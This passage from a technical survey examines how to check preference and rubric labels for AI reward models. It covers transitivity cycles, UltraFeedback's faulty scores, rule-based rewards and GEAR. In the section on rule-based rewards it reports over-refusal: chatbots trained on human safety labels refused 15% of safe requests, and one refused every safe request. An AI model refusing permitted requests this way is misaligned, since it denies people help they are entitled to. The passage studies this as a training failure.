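| Negation | The answer that wins on "which is better?" loses on "which is worse?" | The judge treats the two questions as exact opposites |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | The judge applies one standard to all three comparisons |
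| Dominance | An answer that is better on every rated quality wins overall | The list of qualities is complete, and more of each is better |

The order rule is hard to apply to people because annotators normally see each pair once. A dataset may still show an overall tilt toward one position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), human annotators favored the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have had a slight bias toward whatever they read last, or better models may have written more of the second answers. Either way, the tilt doesn't show that any particular label is wrong.

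A language model can judge each pair of answers in both orders. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three models on human preferences between long answers and found that swapping the order changed their accuracy by at most two percentage points. The models may still have changed many verdicts, because reversals that correct verdicts and reversals that introduce errors cancel out in the accuracy. To find suspicious labels, a developer has to count the individual reversals.

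### A cycle of three answers

Suppose an annotator compares three answers, A, B and C, in pairs, and the correct ranking is A, then B, then C. The three comparisons have eight possible outcomes. Six match a ranking, and the other two are cycles, which break the rule that preferences must be transitive. If the annotator gets only the comparison of A and B wrong, the labels fit the ranking B, A, C, so the rule doesn't detect the error. The same is true if only the comparison of B and C is wrong. An error on A and C alone produces a cycle, so the rule detects one of the three possible single errors. That error is probably the least common, since the best and worst answers should be the easiest to tell apart.

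The cycle also doesn't show which label is wrong. The recorded labels are "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", and reversing any one of them restores a ranking:

| Label assumed to be wrong | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| A beats B | B, C, A |
| B beats C | C, A, B |
| C beats A | A, B, C |

More answers make the rule more sensitive. If an annotator compares every pair among n answers and makes one error, the error goes unnoticed only when the two answers are neighbors in the correct ranking. There are n − 1 such pairs out of n(n − 1)/2, so

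share of single errors detected = 1 − 2/n

The share that can be checked is 80% for ten answers, half for four and zero for two. Popular datasets often have just one pair of answers per prompt. UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-written ratings, has four answers per prompt, but the version developers commonly train on keeps only two.

The strength of each preference can help locate the error. If an annotator rates A much better than B, B much better than C, and C slightly better than A, the last label is the most likely to be wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a different method, which looks for cycles among labels on similar prompts and answers. If labels in a cycle contradict a trusted reward model, the method corrects them or gives them less weight.

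This approach always assumes that the answers can be ranked, because a reward model gives each answer one number and preferences based on those numbers can't form a cycle. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), the same is true of reward models with several heads if they combine the scores into one. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, such a model will treat at least one of those labels as wrong, even if the annotator meant all three.

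### Measuring and repairing consistency

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how well ten language models follow the first three rules. The transitivity score is the share of groups of items, here groups of five, whose comparisons contain no cycle. Comparing every pair among five items can produce 1,024 sets of verdicts, and 120 of these match a ranking, so random guessing would score about 12%. The order and negation scores are the shares of comparisons that obey those rules. The table gives the scores of four of the models when judging which of two summaries is more coherent.

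| Model | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Order | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6% | 95.1% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8% | 91.0% | 76.1% | 48.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.8% | 94.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% |

Mistral-7B has the fewest cycles of the four and agrees least with people. Position bias may partly explain this. The program that searches for cycles uses each pair in one fixed order, so a model that always chose the first summary would have a perfect transitivity score and an order score of zero. A developer should check the order rule before concluding anything from an absence of cycles.

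Cycles can also increase without any loss of accuracy. When Liu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step before each verdict, Gemma-2-9B's transitivity fell from 94.8% to 74.0%, while its agreement with people stayed at about 74%. DeepSeek's chat model also produced more cycles, yet its agreement rose by two points. They suggest that when the models reason, they may apply slightly different standards to different comparisons. In tests by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o broke transitivity 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 Scout 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15.3%, but all three judges matched the human preference in 68–69% of cases.

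The scores still indicate how stable a judge is, since models with fewer cycles tended to give the same verdict when asked repeatedly. Models that obeyed the order rule more consistently also tended to agree more with people, which makes sense because a verdict that depends on the answers' positions isn't based only on their quality.

Liu and colleagues then tried to repair inconsistent training data with a method called REPAIR:

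1. For each answer, it calculates a win–loss rate, which is wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons.
2. It ranks the answers by this rate.
3. It replaces the original labels with new ones that follow the ranking, including labels for pairs that nobody compared. Answers with equal rates get no label.

In the three-answer cycle, every answer has one win and one loss, so all the rates are zero and the method discards all three labels. Comparisons with a fourth answer can provide the evidence to break the tie. Suppose A and B both beat D, and D beats C. A and B now have rates of 1/3, while C and D have −1/3. The method reverses "C beats A", keeps "B beats C" and drops "A beats B", which may have been correct.

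The method can drop labels that nothing contradicts. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, with no other comparisons, B and C each have one win and one loss. Both therefore have a rate of zero, and the method drops "B beats C". Bradley–Terry scores would keep the order, but they tend to differ slightly between answers that nobody has compared, without evidence for the difference.

For the main test, Liu and colleagues used human comparisons of summaries. These labels had few cycles, partly because annotators had compared only some of the pairs, so the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the flipped data and another on the repaired data, and tested both on 200 examples.

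| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| With 10% of labels flipped | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| Repaired | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |

The repair made the model more consistent but didn't bring it closer to human judgment. The repaired data contained twice as many comparisons. With equal amounts of data, consistency still improved, but agreement with people was 69.1%, compared with 71.3% for the flipped data. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to information lost in sampling the repaired comparisons. Neither result shows how many flipped labels the method restored, because the experiment measured the trained model rather than the labels.

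Consistent labels can be useful whether or not they are correct. On a second dataset, of document relevance, training on repaired labels made the model somewhat better at ranking documents as part of a sorting program, because such programs rely on transitivity to skip comparisons. This improvement is a reason to repair a judge's training data, but it isn't evidence that the repaired labels are correct.

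### Comparing preferences with ratings

If annotators also rate each answer on separate qualities, a developer can apply the dominance rule to a single pair without deciding how much each quality matters. If only accuracy and clarity matter, an answer that is better on both should be preferred, however much each one counts.

The weak point is the assumption that nothing else matters. Adding qualities makes the list more complete but leaves fewer pairs to check. If ratings were unrelated and never tied, one answer would be better on every rating in one pair out of eight with four ratings, and in one out of 256 with nine. Real ratings tend to rise and fall together, so the rule applies more often than that, though still less often as qualities are added.

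The rule also assumes that more of a quality is always better. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference rated complexity and verbosity, and a high score on either can be a fault. Jahan and colleagues had programs score answers on nine qualities, then fitted a weight to each quality to predict which answer people preferred. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights, at 0.59 and 0.41, but relevance had a weight of −0.31. They suggest that wordy answers can score high on relevance without pleasing readers. A negative weight can also appear because the scores overlap, so it doesn't prove that people dislike relevance, but it is a reason not to assume from a score's name that higher is better.

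Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences from the same annotators, which gives a rare chance to compare the two. The annotators first rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then said which answer was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference. This suggests that the ratings and preferences rarely contradicted each other, but annotators may have chosen preferences to match the ratings they had just entered, which would hide mistakes as well as prevent them.

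Two kinds of mismatch between ratings and preferences in this dataset are probably not errors. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators preferred one answer. A five-point scale is coarse, so two answers can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. The opposite mismatch, a difference in ratings with no overall preference, made up 7.4% of the samples. Wang and colleagues attribute it to averaging. If two annotators slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second, the average rounds to zero, although each annotator may have been consistent. It is therefore better to check each annotator's entries before combining them.

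One person's ratings and choices can conflict even when the person made no mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychological research from 1971 in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher number. The form of the question affected what they paid attention to. A dominance violation could come from the same effect. Asking the annotator which entry was wrong may not give a reliable answer, since people often fail to notice when someone else has switched their choice.

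### The faulty scores in UltraFeedback

The best-known contradiction in preference data involved labels from a language model. UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. All of its labels came from GPT-4, which rated each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, wrote a critique of it, and gave it an overall score.

To make preference pairs, developers marked the answer with the highest overall score as "chosen" and picked one of the other three at random as "rejected". *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes this version, which has 61,100 training pairs and was used to train the chatbot Zephyr-7B.

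Staff at Argilla, which makes data-labeling software, looked through the highest-scoring chosen answers and noticed that some were poor. When they displayed GPT-4's critiques next to the scores, they saw that the critiques of these answers were highly negative, yet the score was usually 10, the maximum. They quickly found hundreds of such records, reported the bug to the dataset's creators, and eventually narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

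People found this contradiction by sorting and reading. A program could have found it with the rule that an answer with a top score can't also have a harsh critique, but it would have needed a classifier for the tone of the critiques. The dominance rule might have worked without a classifier, by flagging answers that had the top overall score but lower ratings than a rival answer on all four qualities.

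While waiting for a fix, Argilla ignored the overall scores and averaged the four ratings instead. This changed the chosen answer in about half the cases. The bug can explain only a small part of that change, because 2,000 examples are at most 3% of the prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu attributes the change to correcting the bug, but most of it must come from switching to a different score. Ties and close scores probably account for much of the rest, since a small change in method can reorder them.

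About 2,000 records had a score that contradicted its own explanation, which is almost certainly an error. In far more records, the overall score and the average, both reasonable summaries of GPT-4's opinion, favored different answers. Flagging every such disagreement would have produced tens of thousands of flags and made the real errors hard to find.

Argilla trained a chatbot called Notus on the new pairs, and it did better than Zephyr on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots. This doesn't show that the average is the more accurate score, because the new pairs both avoided the faulty scores and changed the scoring method. Argilla left open which method would work better once the scores were fixed. Other researchers have also used the average, including in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which ranks UltraFeedback answers this way to compare parts of the dataset.

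Because GPT-4 wrote the scores, ratings and critiques, we can learn little from this case about how often people contradict themselves. But it does show the value of asking for reasons, because without a critique or ratings, the only way to notice the problem would have been to judge the answers again.

### Conflicts that come from values

UltraFeedback's four ratings leave out safety. Suppose someone asks for a method of self-harm, and one answer describes one while the other refuses. The first answer could rate higher on instruction-following and helpfulness, and no lower on truthfulness or honesty. If an annotator prefers the refusal, a check based on these ratings would count against that label, even though the fault is the missing safety rating.

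*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tested whether UltraFeedback's pairs reflect a general notion of quality or a particular compromise between values. It rescored 500 random pairs with two general reward models and a reward head trained to judge safety.

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, general | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, general | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM's safety head | 45.2% |

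A developer who used the safety head as a check would flag more than half of the pairs, but it would be wrong to call all of those labels errors. The study's interpretation is that the labels favor helpfulness where it conflicts with safety, which is a choice people can dispute. The evidence for this is modest. The agreement rate of 45.2% is only slightly below chance, and many of the 500 prompts probably have no safety issue. On those prompts, small differences in the head's scores may mean very little.

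Conflicting values can also produce cycles. Suppose a user in distress writes to a chatbot, and the three possible answers rank differently on three qualities:

| Rank | Warmth | Safety | Practical detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

An annotator who picks whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. All three choices follow this method correctly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly attributes cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons.

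The columns could also stand for three people. Each person ranks the answers consistently, but majority votes on each pair of answers produce the same cycle. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar example to show that pooled preferences can break transitivity even when each person's preferences are transitive. If a dataset records only the majority label, or collects each comparison from a different person, a developer can't tell this kind of cycle from a labeling error. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a theoretical result that identifying different types of annotators requires rankings of three or more answers, not just comparisons of two. Asking some annotators to rank several answers would therefore help a developer interpret the cycles.

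### Are the cycles random?

If cycles came only from random errors, statisticians could predict their pattern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this on seven language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared 50 items on each of four subjects: jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of atoms. Each model judged every pair many times, with four versions of the question and the items shown in both orders.

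The test relies on a property of models such as Bradley–Terry, in which every item has one score and random noise causes the inconsistencies. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then

P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. In nearly all cases, the language models broke this condition more often than noise around a single ranking could explain. This was also true when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so neither changes in wording nor changes in order can be the whole cause.

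One of the dilemmas asks whom a runaway car should kill. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it held several consistent rankings and used one of them for each choice. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the choices better than one with a single ranking.

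This is good evidence that some cycles are not random slips, but structured choices can still be wrong. City populations have only one correct order, yet describing the models' answers about them took the equivalent of at least two rankings for four of the seven models, and nearly five for OLMo 3 7B. If a stable pattern produces a cycle, more repetitions won't remove it. Whether that pattern reflects a value or a mistake depends on the subject. The experiment tested language models, so it applies most directly to AI-written labels.

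### When people contradict themselves

The closest evidence for people comes from ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The rate of inconsistency was 19.9% in PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, and 35.7% in PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of the similar pairs they had rated, so the inconsistency wasn't limited to a few careless people.

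The PluriHarms figure includes some reasonable differences, because in four of its seven pairs, the prompts differed in meaning and one deserved a higher rating. In the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different technical terms.

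In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistencies involved exactly the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by probable cause, and each cause calls for a different response:

| Probable cause | Cases | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator had no real opinion | 25 | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| The annotator formed an opinion on the spot, and different considerations came to mind each time | 14 | Ask the question in a better way |
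| The annotator misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| The annotator had a real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Keep the rating |

Instructions could help most with the second group. One annotator scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Neutrality can seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have interpreted it differently each time. Neither score is a mistake, and correcting one to match the other would only hide the ambiguity. The researchers sorted the cases by judgment and the sample is small, so the proportions are rough, but only four of the 44 cases looked like ordinary mistakes in carrying out the task.

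### Using the flags to improve the instructions

A developer who deletes or reverses every flagged preference will therefore make some bad corrections. The flags are still useful because they can show where the instructions leave a decision to the annotator. In the example of the user in distress, the cycle appears because nobody has said how to weigh warmth, safety and practical detail. If the instructions are changed to put safety first, the ranking becomes B, C, A, and the label "A beats B", which had been a legitimate choice, becomes an error.

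A reviewer can first ask the same annotator to repeat the flagged comparisons without seeing the earlier labels. If one verdict changes, it may have been a slip or a close call, and a few more repetitions should show which. If all the verdicts stay the same, the reviewer can ask the annotator to explain each one and check whether the standard changed between comparisons. If the reasons favor different qualities, the developer has to decide which quality takes priority, or record the qualities as separate labels and leave the conflict visible.

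Consistency checks miss some differences in interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who differ on whether "helpful" means informative, emotionally supportive or practical. If each annotator applies one meaning throughout, they all pass the checks, so the developer has to ask them how they interpreted the word.

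## Can a constitution or a rubric supply the rules?

Someone has to write the rules that a label check uses, and developers already have long documents to draw on. A *constitution* is a written set of principles for an AI system's behavior, and a *rubric* is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an answer to a given prompt. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. Most rules in these documents cover how a chatbot should behave, but a label check needs rules about which labels can be true together.

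### Rules about behavior and rules about labels

"Refusals should not be judgmental" is a rule about behavior. A chatbot that breaks it has given a bad answer, but that doesn't show that anyone mislabeled the answer. Labeling errors show up when a record breaks a relation between labels, such as "A judgmental refusal is a refusal." If a record is labeled as a judgmental refusal but not as a refusal, at least one of those labels is wrong.

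It would be a serious mistake to treat a rule about how a model should answer as a rule about which labels can both be true. An annotator who enters "refuses: yes" and "judgmental: yes" may have correctly described a bad answer. A program that treated the two labels as mutually exclusive would flag every such record, and developers need these records to train the model not to refuse judgmentally.

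A developer can derive label rules from a behavior rule in three steps:

1. Split the rule into statements that are true or false of an answer, and define each one. Here the statements are "refuses" and "judgmental".
2. For each pair of statements, try to imagine an answer that makes both true, or one true and the other false. If one of these combinations is impossible, the definitions imply a rule.
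3. Add the labels that record a verdict under the policy, such as "ideal refusal", and list the statements that rule the verdict out.

The third step turns a behavior rule into a label rule. If the policy defines an ideal refusal as one without judgmental language, then the label "ideal refusal" excludes the label "judgmental". A chatbot can still write a judgmental refusal, but an annotator who follows the policy can't label it ideal.

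### From Sparrow to rule-based rewards

Developers have gradually moved toward narrower statements. In 2022, DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with a list of rules and a second reward model that predicted whether an answer broke a given rule. According to Mu and colleagues, this took more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced the same year, an AI model replaces human annotators and compares answers using written principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful". A principle this broad leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. It also contains only one concept, so a label check has no relation between concepts to test.

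The rule-based rewards that Mu and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2024 are much more specific. They split a safety policy into 21 yes-or-no *propositions*, such as "refuses", "judgmental" and "contains a short apology". A language model estimates the probability that each one is true of an answer. The policy ranks answers in classes according to which propositions are true of them. When a request calls for a firm refusal, an ideal answer apologizes briefly, refuses and adds nothing else. A judgmental refusal belongs in a lower class, and an answer with disallowed content belongs in the lowest.

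The system adds these judgments to the score of an ordinary reward model:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the probability of a proposition or a class. A program chooses the weights w so that, as far as possible, answers in a higher class score at least one point more than answers in a lower class. In a test with human evaluators, a chatbot trained this way gave unsafe answers to about 3% of unsafe requests and refused about 3% of safe ones. A chatbot trained on human safety labels gave no unsafe answers but refused 15% of the safe requests.

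A detailed policy lets a program flag preferences that break no exclusivity, subsumption or type rule. For example, the annotators mentioned at the start favored answers with a US suicide hotline number wherever the user was. The later policy ranks an answer with US-specific resources below one without them, so a program can now flag the choice when an annotator prefers the answer with the US number and the two are otherwise equal. Because the original instructions were vague, the preference became an error only under the new policy, so the old labels need review.

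Human data can cause problems even when every label is correct. The first chatbot that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety labels refused every safe request in their evaluation. Too few of the safe requests in the training data came with a low-rated refusal, so the reward model never learned that refusing them was bad. Each label could have been correct, so checking the labels against rules would not have revealed the problem.

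### Which label rules follow from the propositions

OpenAI's propositions come with definitions, so a developer can apply the second step to them. The table tests four rules that look plausible.

| Possible rule | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully complies" implies "partially complies" | Yes | A complete response also responds to part of the request |
| "Additional content" applies only to refusals | Yes | The definition is content "beyond a brief refusal" |
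| "Gently encourages help" implies "encourages professional help" | No | The policy's own example is talking to someone you trust |
| "Refuses" excludes "partially complies" | No | An ideal answer to a user in distress can do both |

The last rule, exclusivity, is the most tempting and would do the most damage. For requests about self-harm, the policy calls for a "soft refusal", which declines to give methods but responds with sympathy and suggests help. The policy requires partial compliance in these answers and also favors a statement of inability to comply. A program with the exclusivity rule would therefore flag correct labels on the answers that best follow the policy.

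"Refuses" doesn't exclude "fully complies", because it is true of any answer that contains a clear statement of inability to comply, including one that opens with "I can't help with that" and then describes a method of self-harm. The running example therefore uses "clean refusal" instead.

Rules that involve a verdict also depend on the type of request. Annotators for the human-feedback comparison rated answers from 1 to 7 and were supposed to give a perfect firm refusal a 7. A rating of 7 with "judgmental: yes" would therefore be a violation, but only if the request called for a firm refusal. An automatic classifier also sorted requests by type, and people agreed with it on 85% of those it marked for compliance, 90% of those it marked for a firm refusal, and 96% of those it marked for a soft refusal. A check that relied on the classifier would therefore sometimes apply the wrong rules.

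### How accurate the graders are

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on 518 answers that researchers had labeled by hand. Average accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest.

| Proposition | Smallest | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 21 | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Refuses | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
| Additional content | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |
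| Judgmental | 77.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Fully complies | 37.0% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 82.9% |

The two smaller graders' scores add up to 100% for both "refuses" and "additional content", give or take rounding. We would expect this if one grader marked nearly every answer "yes" and the other marked nearly every answer "no". The small grader's 94.4% for "refuses" may therefore mean that it can't recognize refusals at all. A developer should measure a grader's missed cases and false alarms separately, as with annotators.

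Even the largest grader makes enough mistakes to matter. The policy for firm refusals uses 15 propositions, so if each prediction is 93.6% accurate and the errors are independent, all 15 are correct for only 37% of answers. Most wrong predictions won't break a rule, but those that do will cast doubt on correct human labels. Accuracy may also be lower on new answers, because the researchers tuned the graders' instructions on the same set they used to measure it.

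### Chains of weighted implications

Soft rules account for unreliable predictions. In R2-Guard, the system by Kang and Li described earlier, some of these rules lead directly to "unsafe" and others connect a narrow category to a broader one, so evidence can pass along a chain of rules.

Suppose the classifiers give an answer a 0.9 probability of containing self-harm instructions, 0.5 of being self-harm content and 0.4 of being unsafe. The two rules in the chain, "instructions" implies "self-harm content" and "self-harm content" implies "unsafe", each have a weight of 2. A combination of labels that breaks one of these rules has its original probability multiplied by e^(−2), or about 0.135, relative to combinations that obey both.

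| Instructions | Self-harm content | Unsafe | Original probability | After the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.18 | 0.1800 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.0365 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.18 | 0.0244 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.27 | 0.0365 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.02 | 0.0200 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.03 | 0.0041 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.02 | 0.0200 |
| No | No | No | 0.03 | 0.0300 |

The last column adds up to 0.3515, and the four rows with "unsafe: yes" add up to 0.2444. The new probability of "unsafe" is therefore 0.2444 / 0.3515, or 0.70. With only the second rule, it would be 0.54, so most of the increase comes from the narrow category at the start of the chain. The rules also work backward, lowering the probability of "instructions" from 0.9 to 0.79 because the other two classifiers don't support it.

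A program that learns the weights from human labels also learns the annotators' repeated mistakes, as a classifier does. Kang and Li tried another method that uses no human labels. It generates random sets of category scores, discards those in which a narrow category is likely but its broader category is not, and labels each remaining set unsafe if any category scores above 0.5. On the two datasets they compared, weights learned from this artificial data worked about as well as weights learned from real examples. Because the data involves no annotators, the program can't learn their mistakes, but it gets no information about legitimate exceptions either.

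### Links between the criteria of a rubric

Rubrics have another kind of dependence, in which one criterion deserves credit only if another is met. Training programs often ignore this and add up the points for each criterion separately. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, describe a method called GEAR that takes it into account. A language model reads each rubric before training and connects its criteria with three types of link:

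- A **weak prerequisite** supports another criterion, which can still earn most of its credit alone.
- A **strong prerequisite** is nearly essential, so without it the other criterion earns little.
- An **activation** link decides whether the other criterion applies at all, much like a type check.

Each type has a *retention factor* λ, the share of the dependent criterion's score that remains if the criterion it depends on is definitely not met. The values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0. A judge model first gives criterion i a score p_i from 0 to 1. GEAR then calculates an adjusted score q_i, starting with the criteria that depend on nothing:

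q_i = p_i × product over its prerequisites j of [q_j + (1 − q_j) × λ_ji]

A prerequisite's bracket equals 1 if the prerequisite is certainly met, which leaves the criterion's score unchanged, and λ if it is certainly not met. Criteria that describe mistakes have negative points. The final reward is the sum of each criterion's points times its adjusted score, divided by the total of the positive points.

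The criteria in the next table come from Lv and colleagues' examples about a patient with leg cramps, but the points and the judge's scores are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Judge's score | Depends on | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Explains that the patient's potassium level is normal | 5 | 0.2 | Nothing | 0.20 |
| B. Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause | 5 | 0.9 | A, strongly | 0.32 |
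| C. Suggests a muscle strain | 3 | 0.9 | Nothing | 0.90 |
| D. Adds that warm compresses may help | 2 | 0.8 | C, weakly | 0.77 |

For B, the calculation is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32. Adding up the judge's scores and ignoring the links gives a reward of 0.65. GEAR gives 0.46, mainly because the answer reaches conclusion B without the explanation that supports it. A *hard gate*, which removes all of a criterion's credit when its prerequisite scores below 0.5, gives 0.35.

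### Why hard gates did worst

Lv and colleagues trained chatbots with each method on medical, writing and legal tasks, and a larger judge model scored the results. The table shows the average scores for Qwen2.5-7B. The three main methods ranked in the same order for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Way of combining the criteria | Average score |
|---|---|
| Independent criteria | 66.4 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 |
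| Soft links between random criteria | 65.6 |
| Soft links, all with the same factor | 70.0 |
| GEAR | 72.6 |
| GEAR with much lower retention factors | 68.0 |

Hard gates used the same links as GEAR but did worse than using no links. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noise in the judge's scores and to gates removing credit the answer deserves. For example, suppose a criterion scores 0.9 and its strong prerequisite scores 0.55. If noise lowers the prerequisite's score to 0.45, a hard gate cuts the criterion's score from 0.9 to zero, while GEAR's adjusted score falls only from 0.58 to 0.50.

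The last row of the table supports this explanation. In that version, the factors for weak and strong prerequisites were only 0.13 and 0.002, so a prerequisite that was definitely not met removed nearly all the credit, as a gate would. Unlike a gate, though, GEAR never rounds the prerequisite's own score to yes or no, and this version still beat independent criteria. Rounding therefore probably causes most of the harm. The same lesson applies to label checks, because rounding each prediction before applying a rule makes a 0.51 count the same as a 0.99.

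When Lv and colleagues wrote the conditions into the text of the criteria and then added up the points as usual, the average rose from 66.4 to 69.9. Annotation forms could also include conditions in their questions, such as "If the answer refuses, is the refusal judgmental?"

### What GEAR doesn't check

GEAR corrects the reward but leaves the judge's scores unchanged. It has no step for checking whether a score is wrong, and none of the experiments used it to audit human labels. It also has no links for criteria that exclude each other.

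The rubric's prerequisite links would make poor label rules. An answer can conclude that low potassium is an unlikely cause (B) without explaining that the level is normal (A). The labels "A: no" and "B: yes" are both correct, and only the amount of credit is in question. A developer who reused the links as subsumption rules would flag many correct labels.

Some links are also wrong. Two people reviewed 180 of them and judged 91.7% valid. The medical rubrics have about 11 links each, so if the same rate applies there, a typical rubric contains about one faulty link. The reviewers didn't look for links the model missed.

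An example that Lv and colleagues give the model shows how a reasonable-looking link can fail. The criterion "mentions the patient is pregnant" activates a penalty for recommending a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. The judge scores criteria on the chatbot's answer, so an answer that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy scores zero on the activating criterion and escapes the penalty, although it is arguably the worst possible answer. The link should depend on whether the patient is pregnant, which is a fact about the request.

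### Contradictory and redundant criteria

A rubric's criteria can conflict or overlap even without links between them, so careful rubric writers check for both. For the benchmark in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, a senior reviewer merged them, and a final check looked for contradictions and overlaps. AI judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with these rubrics than with ones they had written themselves.

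Poor criteria can make a judge less accurate than no criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o chose the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% with criteria a model had written from the prompt alone. The paper's method splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes redundant ones and drops any that favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. It also gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated. The full method raised accuracy to 73.3%. With equal weights it was 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from better criteria.

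Redundant criteria distort a score because the same quality earns credit more than once. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about longer opening hours. One answer explains the benefits and drawbacks, but another scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. To correct this, the researchers ask a model which criterion in each pair matters more and calculate weights from the replies. If the replies form a cycle, the model reconsiders them, because a cycle of three criteria would otherwise give all three the same weight.

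Redundant criteria are useful for checking labels, though, as in the earlier example of the extra label "safe". If two criteria with nearly the same meaning get different verdicts, one verdict is probably wrong. A developer could use the overlapping criteria to check labels and leave them out of the score.

Few tools look specifically for contradictions. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine ways a rubric can fail. Redundancy is one, but contradiction has no category of its own. They found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to criteria that a simulated expert panel considered less essential. They also had an AI model look for flaws in 480 rubrics they had deliberately damaged and 60 they had left unchanged. It recognized only 18% of the unchanged rubrics as sound, so the fact that a model reports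 a flaw in a rule isn't enough reason to discard it.

### Predicting one verdict from the others

If the verdicts on an answer's criteria depend on each other, a program could try to predict each verdict from the rest and flag the unlikely ones. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, using a model from educational testing. The model treats criteria like exam questions of varying difficulty, estimates an answer's overall quality from its other verdicts, and uses that estimate to predict the withheld verdict.

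When one answer met a criterion and another didn't, the model gave the first a higher probability about two-thirds of the time (an AUROC of 0.66). A plain average of the other verdicts did equally well. Both are better than chance but far too weak to establish that a verdict is wrong.

The model treats verdicts as independent once the answer's quality is known. This fails when criteria are logically related, because even among answers of equal quality, one that fully complies must also partially comply. A combined model could use overall quality for the general pattern and add rules for logically related pairs of criteria, but Yazdani and colleagues include no such rules.

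### Contradictions in published specifications

Deriving rules from a published document also assumes that the document is consistent. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the OpenAI Model Spec in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They extracted 405 rules, each with when it applies and what behavior it requires. They grouped related rules with the same level of authority, since conflicts between levels are already resolved by higher-level rules overriding lower ones.

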